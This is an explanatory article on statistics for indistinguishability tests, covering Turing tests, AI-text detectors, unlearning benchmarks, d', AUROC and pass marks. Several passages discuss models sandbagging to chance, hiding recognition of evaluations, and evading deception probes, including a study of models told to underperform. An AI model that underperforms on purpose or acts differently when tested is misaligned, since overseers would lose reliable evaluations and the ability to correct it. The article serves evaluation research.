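# Setting pass thresholds when perfect performance looks like chance

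## What kind of test is passed by scoring no better than chance?

In an indistinguishability test, the ideal outcome is that an observer cannot tell two sources apart. Suppose 100 judges each read two short texts, one by a person and one by a machine, and pick the one they think the machine wrote. If 52 pick correctly, they have done about as well as judges tossing a coin, who would average 50. Whoever built the machine to write like a person will be inclined to call this a pass.

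The best-known test of this kind is the imitation game that Alan Turing described in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) describes it as both an indistinguishability test and a statistical test, decided by a jury and never by a single judge. One judge's wrong pick shows very little, since a guesser is wrong half the time. Several other parts of AI research now use tests with the same structure, in which the observer may be a human judge, a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) or a language model. In all of them, a score near the chance level is a result that someone wants. The chance level is the score expected from pure guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four.

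### Three ways to get 52 out of 100

The simplest explanation of the 52 is that the two sources do not differ. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works through the ideal case. If a human source and a machine source produce every possible text with the same probability, no detector of any design can beat a coin toss, because the text contains nothing for it to find. (The usual measure of the gap is total variation distance, which is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.)

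The texts may also differ in ways that these judges missed. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, call this a failure of readout and distinguish it from a failure of encoding, where the text carries no information about its source. They paired answers by people and by the language model GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Human judges did only slightly better than chance at picking the human answer, but a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors separated the same two kinds of answer with 92.5% accuracy. A test with too few judges can also miss a real difference. If judges in general would be right 55% of the time, a sample of 100 will still produce 52 or fewer correct picks about three times in ten.

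A score at chance can also mean that somebody was hiding a difference. The crudest way is to reveal nothing. Jones and Bergen (2023) point out in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that a silent player would leave the interrogator guessing and so would score 50%. Judges can hide a difference too. If the 100 judges were copies of a language model with some reason to conceal its abilities, the model could recognise the machine's text every time and still answer at random. Human players can also obscure the difference, as some did in Jones and Bergen's online game by pretending to be an AI for fun, which made real people harder to tell from machines.

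### Who wants the chance score

In an imitation test, the imitator's goal is for judges to do no better than chance. *BEAGLE* (2026), which describes a system that generates imitation student work, reports a result similar to the 52 out of 100. Its 71 participants made 852 judgments about whether a piece of work was real, and 450 of them (52.8%) were correct. Aiming for this score means aiming to deceive, at least within the game. Cameron Jones said in an article from UC San Diego, "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models."

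Schnell calls AI-text detection Turing's game played backward. Turing's interrogator could ask more questions, but a detector has only the finished essay. A teacher who uses a detector wants it to score far above chance, while a student who handed in machine-written work wants it to score no better than chance. That result wouldn't help an honest student, because a detector that guesses flags honest and dishonest writers equally often.

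Exams are less straightforward, since an examinee who lacks the skill being tested scores at chance without trying. Developers therefore aim for a chance score in machine unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. WMDP is a benchmark of four-option questions on hazardous knowledge. In theory, a model that has lost the dangerous texts behind the questions will fall towards 25%. *SHRED* (2026) reports that this theory holds only weakly, because many of the questions depend on knowledge outside those texts. A model could lose all of the texts and still score well above chance.

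Unlearning researchers also run attacks that try to work out whether given examples were in a model's training data. A lower score is not always better, because an attack that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time. Anyone can reverse its answers. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore measures the distance from chance in either direction for each saved version of a model before averaging. Otherwise, one version at 60% and another at 40% would average to 50%, a perfect score.

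An examinee who has the skill may want the chance score as well. Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's ability on an evaluation, and a model might do it if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows an argument from clinical psychologists' tests for faked symptoms. People who cannot answer score at chance, so someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers in order to avoid them. A careful faker would therefore aim for chance. Cacioli told three small models to underperform on ten-option questions, where chance is 10%, and none fell significantly below it in any of four subjects. In law, Llama-3-8B dropped from 26.4% to 15.6%, most of the way to chance, and would look like a weaker model on its score alone, though it got there largely by favouring the letters E and F regardless of the question.

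Deception probes raise the same worry. A deception probe is a classifier meant to distinguish a model's lies from its honest statements using its activations, the numbers the model computes while producing text. The probe's developers want it to score well above chance, but a model that meant to deceive them would benefit if the probe scored no better than chance.

Designers of safety tests are in the imitator's position, because they want a model to be unable to tell their tests from real use. A model that notices a test may behave well only while the test lasts, or may deliberately underperform. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models a mixture of transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked them which were which. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test"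 score than a randomly chosen real one. Test designers would want an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. The method assumes that the models answer honestly, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so a score of 0.5 from a future model could mean either that it failed to recognise the tests or that it recognised them and hid this.

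### One item at a time, or two

The 100 judges did a two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) task, in which the observer gets one item from each source and must say which is which. In a yes/no design, the observer gets one item at a time and says which source it came from. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, warn that researchers sometimes confuse the two designs because both offer two possible answers, and they cite one of Kopiez's earlier papers as an example. They prefer the yes/no design when it is closer to real life. A listener who wonders whether a guitar was recorded through a real amplifier or a digital simulation normally hears only one recording, so 177 participants in their example study heard the recordings one at a time.

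The test design affects what chance looks like. In a 2AFC test, an observer may favour one side but cannot call both items machine-made. In a yes/no test, an observer can favour one answer throughout, and someone who always says "human" will be right about every human.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used a yes/no design in which each participant talked for five minutes with either a person or a program and then judged whether it was human. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. The 54% is the rate at which GPT-4 passed as human, though it is easy to mistake for an accuracy close to chance. Given equal numbers of each, participants would have been right about 67% of the people and 46% of the GPT-4 conversations, or 56.5% overall.

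The same figures supply two terms that recur in detection tasks. If the observer is trying to detect machines, the true positive rate, the share of machine cases flagged, is 46%, and the false positive rate, the share of other cases flagged, is 33%. An observer with no ability flags both groups at the same rate, whatever that rate is, so in a yes/no test chance means equal rates. The participants who judged the imitation student work in *BEAGLE* came close to this, saying "real" about 62.2% of the real work and 56.6% of the imitation. The sensitivity index, d', expresses the gap between two such rates as one number, separate from any general lean towards one answer.

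The chance that a flagged essay came from a machine depends not only on these two rates but also on the base rate, which is the share of machine-written essays among those the teacher tests. Schnell imagines a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and gives it 10,000 essays, of which 1% are machine-written. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 machine essays and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are right. If half of the essays were machine-written, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right.

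### What a significance test can and cannot say

To decide whether 52 out of 100 differs from guessing, a statistician starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. Here the null hypothesis is that every judge had a 50% chance of being right. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from expectation as the actual one, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the analysis are true. For 52 out of 100 it is 0.76, and by convention researchers call a result significant only when p is 0.05 or less. The calculation assumes that the judges were guessing, so 0.76 is not the probability that they were (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*).

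A confidence interval is more informative. It gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals contain the true value. For the 100 judges, it runs from roughly 42% to 62%, so the data fit both judges with no ability and judges who are right 60% of the time.

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. If the judges' true accuracy were 60%, a panel of 100 would reach significance about 46% of the time. If their accuracy were 55%, the panel would reach significance 13% of the time, and raising that to 88% would take about 1,000 judges.

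Researchers can check the test itself by including a positive control, a case with a known difference that the test should detect. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Their participants took it for human in only 22% of games, so they were plainly not all guessing. This evidence is useful but limited, because ELIZA is very unlike a person and a judge who catches it could still miss something subtler. A judge who is hiding an ability can also get the easy cases right and guess on the rest.

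A negative control is a case with no difference to detect, so the score should be at chance. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the "human" and "AI" labels on their texts 1,000 times to see what their statistical model would score when the labels meant nothing. If such a control scores well above chance, something other than the writing is revealing the answer.

### Who has to prove what

Ordinary significance tests put the burden of proof on whoever claims a difference. This is sensible in most research, because a small or careless study usually won't produce the significant result the scientist needs. In an indistinguishability test, however, the claim is that there is no difference, so a small or careless study helps the person making the claim. With ten judges, even eight correct picks give a p-value of 0.11, which a builder who reads "not significant" as "indistinguishable" would count as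 a pass.

Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, saw this problem in Turing's game. They wrote that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing, and asked "how hard should one look for the thing that might not be there". A pass means either that the machine is intelligent or that the judge did not ask the right questions. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, makes the general statistical point that a p-value can count against the null hypothesis but never in its favour, and that a non-significant result does not show whether the effect was absent or the study lacked the power to find it.

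Researchers usually mistake a non-significant finding for evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles and estimated that between 76% and 85% of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant finding make this mistake. Only 4% to 8% openly consider that the effect might exist but have gone undetected. More training offers little protection, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies that found widespread misreadings of p-values even among people with advanced statistical education.

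In a test of imitation student work, 450 of 852 judgments were correct. *BEAGLE* reports p = 0.053 for this result and takes it as a sign that the imitations are hard to distinguish from real student work. One more correct judgment would have brought the p-value below 0.05, and by the same reasoning the system would have failed.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had more than eleven thousand paired trials, enough that an effect far too small to matter could count as a significant departure from chance. Likewise, if 10,000 judges had produced the same 52%, the p-value would have been below 0.001. Whether an imitator passes such a test therefore depends partly on the number of judges. Both papers instead used equivalence tests, which require evidence that any difference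 is smaller than a stated margin and so return the burden of proof to the side that claims sameness. This solves the problem of small samples, but it doesn't help when judges don't know what to look for or when a party is hiding something, because in those cases the scores really are at chance.

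## What do accuracy, AUROC and d' mean near chance?

The percentage of correct answers depends both on how well an observer can tell the sources apart and on how the observer tends to answer. Signal detection theory separates the two. It grew out of 1950s engineering work on detecting signals in noisy channels, and researchers now use it to study tasks such as baggage screening and medical diagnosis. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of a walk on a foggy night. Footsteps, a trace of perfume and a faint outline all add to the evidence that someone is approaching, and the amount of evidence varies from night to night even when the street is empty.

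### Two bell curves and a criterion

Suppose a judge reads texts, and each text gives the judge some amount of evidence that a machine wrote it. Over many texts, this evidence forms two bell curves, one for human texts and one for machine texts. The standard model assumes that the curves are equally wide. d' is how far the centre of the machine curve lies above the centre of the human curve, measured in standard deviations. When d' is 0, the curves coincide.

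The judge labels a text "machine" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off k, called the criterion. The hit rate H (the true positive rate) is the share of machine texts that exceed k, and the false-alarm rate F (the false positive rate) is the share of human texts that do.

To work back from these rates to the curves, we need the function z, which turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1, because 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its centre. The criterion is k above the centre of the human curve, so z(F) = −k. It is k − d' above the centre of the machine curve, so z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting the first from the second gives

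d' = z(H) − z(F)

The k has cancelled out, so in this model d' does not depend on how readily the judge says "machine".

The neutral place for the criterion is halfway between the two centres, at d'/2. The bias, c, is the distance from there to the judge's actual criterion:

c = k − d'/2 = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

A positive c means the judge leans towards "human". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives both formulas. Landy uses c for k itself, so two papers can report different values of c for the same data.

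Jones and Bergen's participants, with rates of 46% and 33%, had a d' of 0.34 and a slight lean towards "human" (c = 0.27).

### How a judge can score 52% and still tell the sources apart

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts one at a time, flags 50 of the machine texts and 4 of the human ones as machine-written, and calls the rest human. The judge is right about 50 + 996 = 1,046 of the 2,000, or 52.3%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the judge flags machine texts more than twelve times as often as human ones. Since z(0.05) is −1.64 and z(0.004) is −2.65, d' is 1.01 and the criterion, c, is 2.15, which is very large. With the same d' and a neutral criterion (c = 0), the judge would score 69%.

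A careful judge could answer this way. Landy shows that the criterion giving the most correct answers depends on the base rate. A judge with this d' who expected about one text in ten to be machine-made would put the criterion almost exactly here. If d' were only 0.3, the same expectation would push the criterion more than seven standard deviations up, and the judge would practically never say "machine".

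Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether bias and sensitivity vary independently when the judges are language models. He asked several models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. The higher figure moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever figure it was given, so the criterion could not move. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. That change is small relative to a d' of 1 but almost half of a d' of 0.3, so a change of prompt can matter near chance.

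The formula for d' also gives no finite value when a rate is 0% or 100%. A judge who flagged 5 of 100 machine texts and none of 100 human ones would get an infinite d'. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total, which gives this judge a d' of 0.98. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people trying to spot AI teammates, uses this correction.

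Another weakness of d' is that it assumes equally wide bell curves. If the widths differ, d' changes with bias. Stanislaw and Todorov consider this assumption especially doubtful. Researchers can check it with confidence ratings, but not with a plain yes/no test.

### Why 2AFC accuracy equals AUROC

In a 2AFC test, the judge compares two amounts of evidence and picks the text with more. The machine text's lead over the human text is d' on average. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two texts' evidence, 1 and 1, add up to 2. The judge is right whenever the lead is positive, so

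proportion correct = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position back into a share. In a yes/no test with a neutral criterion, the proportion correct is Φ(d'/2). For a d' of 0.3, the 2AFC figure is Φ(0.212), or 58.4%, and the yes/no figure is Φ(0.15), or 56.0%.

| d' | 2AFC accuracy and AUROC | Yes/no accuracy, neutral criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 52.0% |
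| 0.3 | 58.4% | 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 84.1% |

AUROC shares a column with 2AFC accuracy because the two are equal for a judge with no position bias. AUROC is the probability that a random machine text carries more evidence of machine authorship than a random human text. A 2AFC trial draws one text of each kind, and an unbiased judge is right exactly when the machine text carries more. This holds even if the evidence is not normally distributed.

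AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. This area equals the probability that a random machine text shows more evidence of being machine-written than a random human text. If we set the criterion at one machine text's level of evidence, the share of human texts below it is one minus the false-alarm rate, which is also the width of a thin horizontal strip under the curve. Averaging this share over all the machine texts gives the probability, and it also adds up the strips to give the whole area.

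AUROC can detect ability that doesn't show in a model's yes/no answers. In 23 of Laubrock's 36 conditions with a plain prompt, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so accuracy would have been a poor measure of its ability to tell AI texts from human ones. Laubrock therefore ranked the texts by how much more probable the model made the answer "AI" than "human" and calculated AUROC from the ranking.

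Two sources can differ even when the AUROC is 0.5. Suppose that human and machine answers both have normally distributed lengths with the same average, but human lengths have twice the standard deviation. Ranking the answers by length then gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A judge who calls answers near the average length "machine" and very short or long ones "human" would still be right 66% of the time.

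### What the best possible observer could do

Total variation distance describes the sources themselves, whoever is judging. For each possible text x, take the gap between the probability that the human source produces it and the probability that the machine source does. Then add up the sizes of the gaps and halve the total:

TV = ½ Σ |P_human(x) − P_machine(x)|

Suppose that people and the machine only ever reply "Yes", "Sure" or "Certainly". People use these replies 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the machine uses them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The gaps are 0.10, 0 and 0.10, and TV is half their sum, or 0.10. The best judge calls "Yes" human and "Certainly" machine, and guesses when the reply is "Sure". That judge correctly identifies about 65% of the human replies and 45% of the machine ones, or 55% overall if the two are equally common.

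The general rule follows in the same way. With equal base rates, the best judge always names the likelier source, so each text contributes half of the larger of its two probabilities to the judge's accuracy. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Over all texts, the half-sums add up to 1 and the half-gaps add up to TV, so

best accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

Schnell states the same result as a minimum error of (1 − TV)/2. The limit applies to judges who see one item at a time. With a pair to compare, the best judge of the three replies would reach 56.5%, so a 2AFC score can legitimately exceed (1 + TV)/2. AUROC also has its own higher ceiling, which matters for text detectors. The limit also assumes equal base rates. If 90% of the replies were human, a judge could score 90% by always saying "human".

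For two equally wide bell curves 0.3 standard deviations apart, TV is 0.12 and the ceiling on accuracy is 56.0%, the same figure found earlier for a neutral judge. These curves describe one judge's evidence, and the texts may differ by more than that judge detects. Reducing a text to a single amount of evidence can lose information about its source but cannot add any. So if a judge's true accuracy is 56%, the texts' TV is at least 0.12, but a true accuracy of 50% doesn't put an upper limit on it.

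Cryptographers use a closely related idea when they call two sources indistinguishable. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI systems. An imitator passes against another agent if a copy of that agent, acting as judge, can tell the two apart with probability at most ½ + ε, where ε is a small allowance. The paper defines the judge's distinguishing advantage as accuracy minus ½. Another convention doubles this to 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a perfect judge scores 1. An accuracy of 56% is an advantage of 0.06 on the first scale and 0.12 on the second.

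With equal base rates, the doubled advantage equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and for the best possible judge it equals TV. For an actual judge, it mixes ability and bias, as accuracy does. The judge who flagged 5% of machine texts and 0.4% of human ones has a doubled advantage of only 0.046. Mitropolsky and colleagues also define a stricter standard, which requires the two agents' outputs to be statistically close in every context. They say there is no good way to test it, because there may be infinitely many contexts to try.

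### Correcting for guessing

Since a guesser gets half of a 2AFC test right, researchers sometimes rescale scores so that chance becomes 0 and perfection stays at 1:

corrected score = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance)

Correcting for guessing turns a 2AFC score of 58.4% into 16.8%. The correction assumes that judges either know the answer or guess blindly, and the corrected score is the share who know. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, a guide to the statistics of tasting tests, says that it is almost always unreasonable to assume that people either always or never discriminate. In the signal detection model, a score of 58.4% corresponds to a d' of 0.3, and a judge at that level gets a little evidence from every pair but is never certain.

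The corrected score changes when the same judges take a different test. In the triangle test, common in food research, the judge has to find the odd one out of three samples, two of one kind and one of the other. Chance is one third. By Christensen's formulas, judges with a d' of 0.3 would get 34.2% right, or 1.2% after correcting for guessing. So the same ability looks like 17% of judges knowing the answer in one test and 1% in the other.

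Judges do badly in the triangle test because they don't know in which direction the odd sample differs. They have to compare the distances between all three samples, and ordinary variation easily hides a small difference. The lower chance level doesn't explain this, because if the same judges saw one machine text and two human ones and had to say which was the machine's, chance would still be one third, but they would get about 42% right. To have an 80% chance of a significant result (one-sided, at the 5% level), researchers would need about 220 answers from such judges in a 2AFC test and roughly 20,000 in a triangle test. A chance score in a triangle test is therefore weak evidence that two things are alike.

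### What forced choice cures and what it adds

The judge who calls nearly everything human would do better on a 2AFC test, where a d' of 1.01 would make them right about 76% of the time. According to Düvel and Kopiez, 2AFC studies also need slightly fewer participants than yes/no studies to detect the same effect.

But a judge can still favour a position even when it can't favour a label. Suppose a judge picks the first text 95% of the time when the machine text comes first, and 80% of the time when it comes second. If both orders are equally common, the judge is right 57.5% of the time. The same formulas, with "first" in place of "machine", give this judge an accuracy of about 66% without the position bias. Dividing the difference between the two z values by √2 gives the d' of a yes/no test. Without this division, the reported value is 1.4 times too large.

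Position bias is common in people. *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures* (Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney, 2008) re-analysed 17 earlier experiments and found little evidence that tests presenting two items in succession are unbiased. A new experiment in the paper also rejected the √2 relation between yes/no and forced-choice sensitivity, so the conversions above are model predictions and will not hold exactly for every group of judges.

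Language models have the same weakness. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by asking each to choose the better of two news summaries, then showing it the same pair in the opposite order. Depending on the model and prompt layout, the judge picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, on 24% to 53% of pairs. It usually favoured the summary next to the original article.

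Near chance, answers may also depend on one another. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* describes an experiment in which observers near chance gave longer runs of identical answers than independent choices would produce. Their answers therefore violated the usual significance test's assumption of independence.

Part of the problem is that observers in a forced-choice task can't answer "I can't tell". *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) suggests that undecided observers favour one position when they guess. A model built on this idea fits forced-choice data as well as the standard model with a shifted criterion, but the two give different estimates of sensitivity. The paper proposes letting observers say they are undecided. When Zarei and colleagues offered their models an "Equal" option and had them first assess the summaries criterion by criterion, disagreement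 between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. The study of AI teammates also allowed "Not sure" as an answer.

Such an option brings back some of the bias that forced choice removed, because cautious observers will use it more often than confident ones. Landy describes an alternative in which observers rate their confidence on a five-step scale. The researcher can then treat each step as a possible criterion and trace the whole curve of hit rates against false-alarm rates.

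The high chance level also makes weak ability hard to detect. A judge who recognised 10% of pairs and guessed at the rest would average 55%, and 100 answers are seldom enough to distinguish that from chance.

### Scores below chance

Reversing a reliably wrong judge's answers makes them useful, as with the attacks used in unlearning research. An AUROC of 0.24 becomes 0.76, and a d' of −1 becomes 1. Bias can't explain these below-chance scores, because moving the criterion raises or lowers the hit and false-alarm rates together. It can't push the hit rate below the false-alarm rate when machine texts carry more of the evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov give two other explanations for a negative d': sampling error, and observers who mix up the two responses. A large enough sample takes care of sampling error.

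Several of Laubrock's models had a clearly negative d'. A post-trained version of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, had a d' of −1.01 on newspaper articles, so in about three out of four pairs of one human and one AI text, it leaned more towards "AI" for the human text. GPT-4 also fell reliably below chance in one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks. Below-chance exam scores can similarly reveal knowledge.

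Reversing a classifier's answers works only if it errs in the same direction on new texts. Laubrock trained classifiers on some models' internal activations to separate human from AI newspaper articles. Without retraining, the classifiers sorted chat messages the wrong way round, because the features that marked AI writing in the articles marked human writing in the messages. A researcher who finds a below-chance score should therefore check the reversed rule on fresh texts of the same kind.

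Some standard methods discard this information. Christensen's software treats any result below chance as chance, so a triangle-test score of 25% gives a d' of 0. That makes sense if below-chance scores can only be bad luck, but a misled judge can be consistently wrong. The definition used by Mitropolsky and colleagues sets only an upper limit on the judge's success, so an imitator would pass even if the judge were right just 20% of the time. A pass criterion for indistinguishability also needs a lower limit.

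## What score should count as passing an imitation test?

Researchers have used at least four pass marks for imitation tests, and the same result can pass under one and fail under another. In an online game that Jones and Bergen ran in 2023, players judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human in 49.7% of games, and judged real people to be human in 66%. GPT-4's score was far above a pass mark of 30%, just below one of 50%, and well below the rate for real people.

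### The 30% mark

Turing predicted in 1950 that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. Such a machine would fool interrogators at least 30% of the time, and 30% later became a popular pass mark. The organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had convinced 10 of 30 judges, according to Giunti's *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025). *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) describes a later online game with more than 1.5 million players, whose makers also declared a pass, although players recognised the AI about six times in ten.

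Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that Turing's 70% figure was a separate prediction, not the condition for passing. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, call its use in the Goostman case a misreading. The figure is also a very low standard for indistinguishability. An interrogator who compares a person with a machine and is right 70% of the time has a d' of 0.74, far better than guessing. Even ELIZA, which scored 22% in Jones and Bergen's 2024 study, was within the margin of error of the 30% needed to pass, since its uncertainty interval ran from 15% to 31%.

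Goostman's result was also uncertain, because thirty judges give only a rough estimate of the average interrogator's verdict. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 30 runs from 19% to 51%. If two of the ten judges it fooled had decided otherwise, Goostman would have fallen below the pass threshold.

### Turing's own comparison

In the original version of Turing's game, a man pretended to be a woman, a woman answered as herself, and an interrogator had to say which was which. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Wellyanto and colleagues read this as setting the pass mark at a human impostor's success rate, which researchers have to measure.

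Temtsin and colleagues found that interrogators were right 43% of the time when a man imitated a woman. To pass, a machine would have had to keep them to about the same rate. Against GPT-4 Turbo, they were right 97% of the time.

This comparison is fair to the machine in one respect, because the man it competes with also has to deceive. In the usual version of the test, the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest. However, the comparison doesn't test indistinguishability. If interrogators caught the men 80% of the time, a machine they caught 80% of the time would pass.

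Wellyanto and colleagues apply a similar idea to one person. They built a language-model system from ten years of one author's messages and had it compete against the author's friends at impersonating the author. Interrogators who knew the author picked the system over a friend in 7 of 10 rounds. When the system played against the real author, they picked the author in 13 of 20. The 95% intervals are about 40% to 89% and 43% to 82%, so both results are consistent with guessing and with a large difference. Wellyanto and colleagues call the figures suggestive and do not claim a pass.

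### 50%, or the rate at which people pass

In 2024, Jones and Bergen ran a two-party test in which each interrogator talked to one witness, either a person or a program. They set the pass mark at 50%, reasoning that interrogators who call a machine human half the time are no better than chance at identifying machines. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time (interval 44% to 63%), which met this standard. But they judged real people to be human 67% of the time, a significantly higher rate (p = 0.017), so GPT-4 would have failed if the pass mark were the human rate.

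Giunti distinguishes absolute criteria, such as 50%, from relative ones, such as the rate at which people are judged human, and argues that 50% suits only the three-party game. In the two-party game, the machine should have to match the human rate. This fits the yes/no design, where a judge performing at chance labels machines and people "human" equally often.

GPT-4 passed the 50% test, but it could have failed with the same responses if the interrogators had been more suspicious. Only about a quarter of the conversations in this study were with a person, but interrogators said "human" in roughly half of them. Suppose they had known the true share and become suspicious enough to judge only half of the real people to be human. With the same ability to tell people from GPT-4 (a d' of 0.34), they would have judged GPT-4 to be human 37% of the time.

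The human rate also changes. Jones and Bergen suggest that real people score below 100% because people now expect more of AI. When programs were poor, interrogators could assume that a fluent partner was a person. As programs improve, interrogators will reject more real people, and the mark that a machine must reach will fall. This is fine if the test is meant to measure whether interrogators can tell people and machines apart. But a pass rate is hard to interpret without the human rate from the same study, and lazy or joking human witnesses can lower the mark.

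A machine can also be judged human more often than real people are. In Rathi, Bergen and Jones's *Judging the Judges*, 50 participants each read 50 transcripts of earlier two-party games and judged real people to be human 73% of the time. They judged the language model GPT-4o to be human 84% of the time when it was prompted to write informally and make spelling mistakes, significantly more often than the people. A sarcastic version scored 64%, which passes a 50% threshold but is below the human rate. For the informal version, d' is −0.38, so GPT-4o was about as far from indistinguishable as GPT-4 was in the 2024 study (d' = 0.34), but in the opposite direction.

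Reporting sensitivity separately from the criterion avoids some of this confusion, and Zhao and colleagues do so for both human and AI interrogators.

### One person and one machine

Jones and Bergen (2026; preprint 2025) used Turing's original format in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which one was the person.

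In a two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) test, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a person, so a general lean towards answering "human" can't help the machine. A witness wins when the interrogator picks it as the person, so the machine's and the humans' win rates must add up to 100%. If the machine wins 40% of games, its human opponents win 60%. The two rates are equal only at 50%, so requiring the machine to reach 50% is the same as requiring it to match the human rate.

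In a three-party test, the human rate is not an independent benchmark. Human witnesses won 77% of their games against ELIZA but 27% against GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 was the stronger opponent. The machine's score also depends on the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen had earlier given this as a reason to prefer the two-party format, in which nobody's score depends on how human a third player seems.

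They also draw different conclusions from the two formats. They write that a model that does well in a two-party test might be easy to mistake for a person, but that a model that wins 50% of three-party games is indistinguishable from a person. The first claim is right, but the second holds only for the average interrogator in the study, and only if the true rate is 50%, which a limited number of games can't establish exactly.

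Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed 1,023 games. They tested ELIZA and three language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1-405B. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA had a persona prompt, which told them to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In others, they had only a basic prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave some background on the game. The table shows how often each program won. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

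| Program | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107: 69% (60–77%) | 111 of 147: 76% (68–82%) |
| LLaMA, persona | 49 of 108: 45% (36–55%) | 90 of 139: 65% (57–72%) |
| LLaMA, basic prompt | 14 of 53: 26% (16–40%) | 33 of 70: 47% (36–59%) |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 18 of 65: 28% (18–40%) | 32 of 76: 42% (32–53%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60: 18% (11–30%) | 20 of 73: 27% (18–39%) |
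| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 9 of 54: 17% (9–29%) | 18 of 71: 25% (17–37%) |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games, LLaMA with the persona won 56%, and ELIZA won 23%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36%, still enough to pass at the 30% mark.

### What ELIZA can show

ELIZA was again the positive control. In the 2024 study, Jones and Bergen decided in advance that GPT-4 could pass only if interrogators reliably identified ELIZA as a machine, and they made the same check here. ELIZA's win rate was significantly below 50% in both groups, which they take as evidence that the test was sensitive enough.

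Rahimov and colleagues are less impressed, arguing that a test is poor if interrogators catch a program as simple as ELIZA only about three times in four. A crude calculation gives this some support. If every interrogator had either spotted ELIZA with certainty or tossed a coin, 37% of the undergraduates' verdicts and 55% of the online workers' would have been coin tosses. The true shares are probably lower, because some interrogators had reasons for choosing ELIZA as the human, including a few who thought an AI would never be so rude.

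The language models with the basic prompt are better controls for subtler differences, because they are fluent and differ from people in less obvious ways. The undergraduates usually identified them, picking LLaMA as the human 26% of the time and GPT-4.5 28% of the time. Among the online workers, neither model's win rate was significantly below 50%. These workers also picked LLaMA with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real people. The ELIZA check didn't reveal the online workers' difficulty, because both groups passed it.

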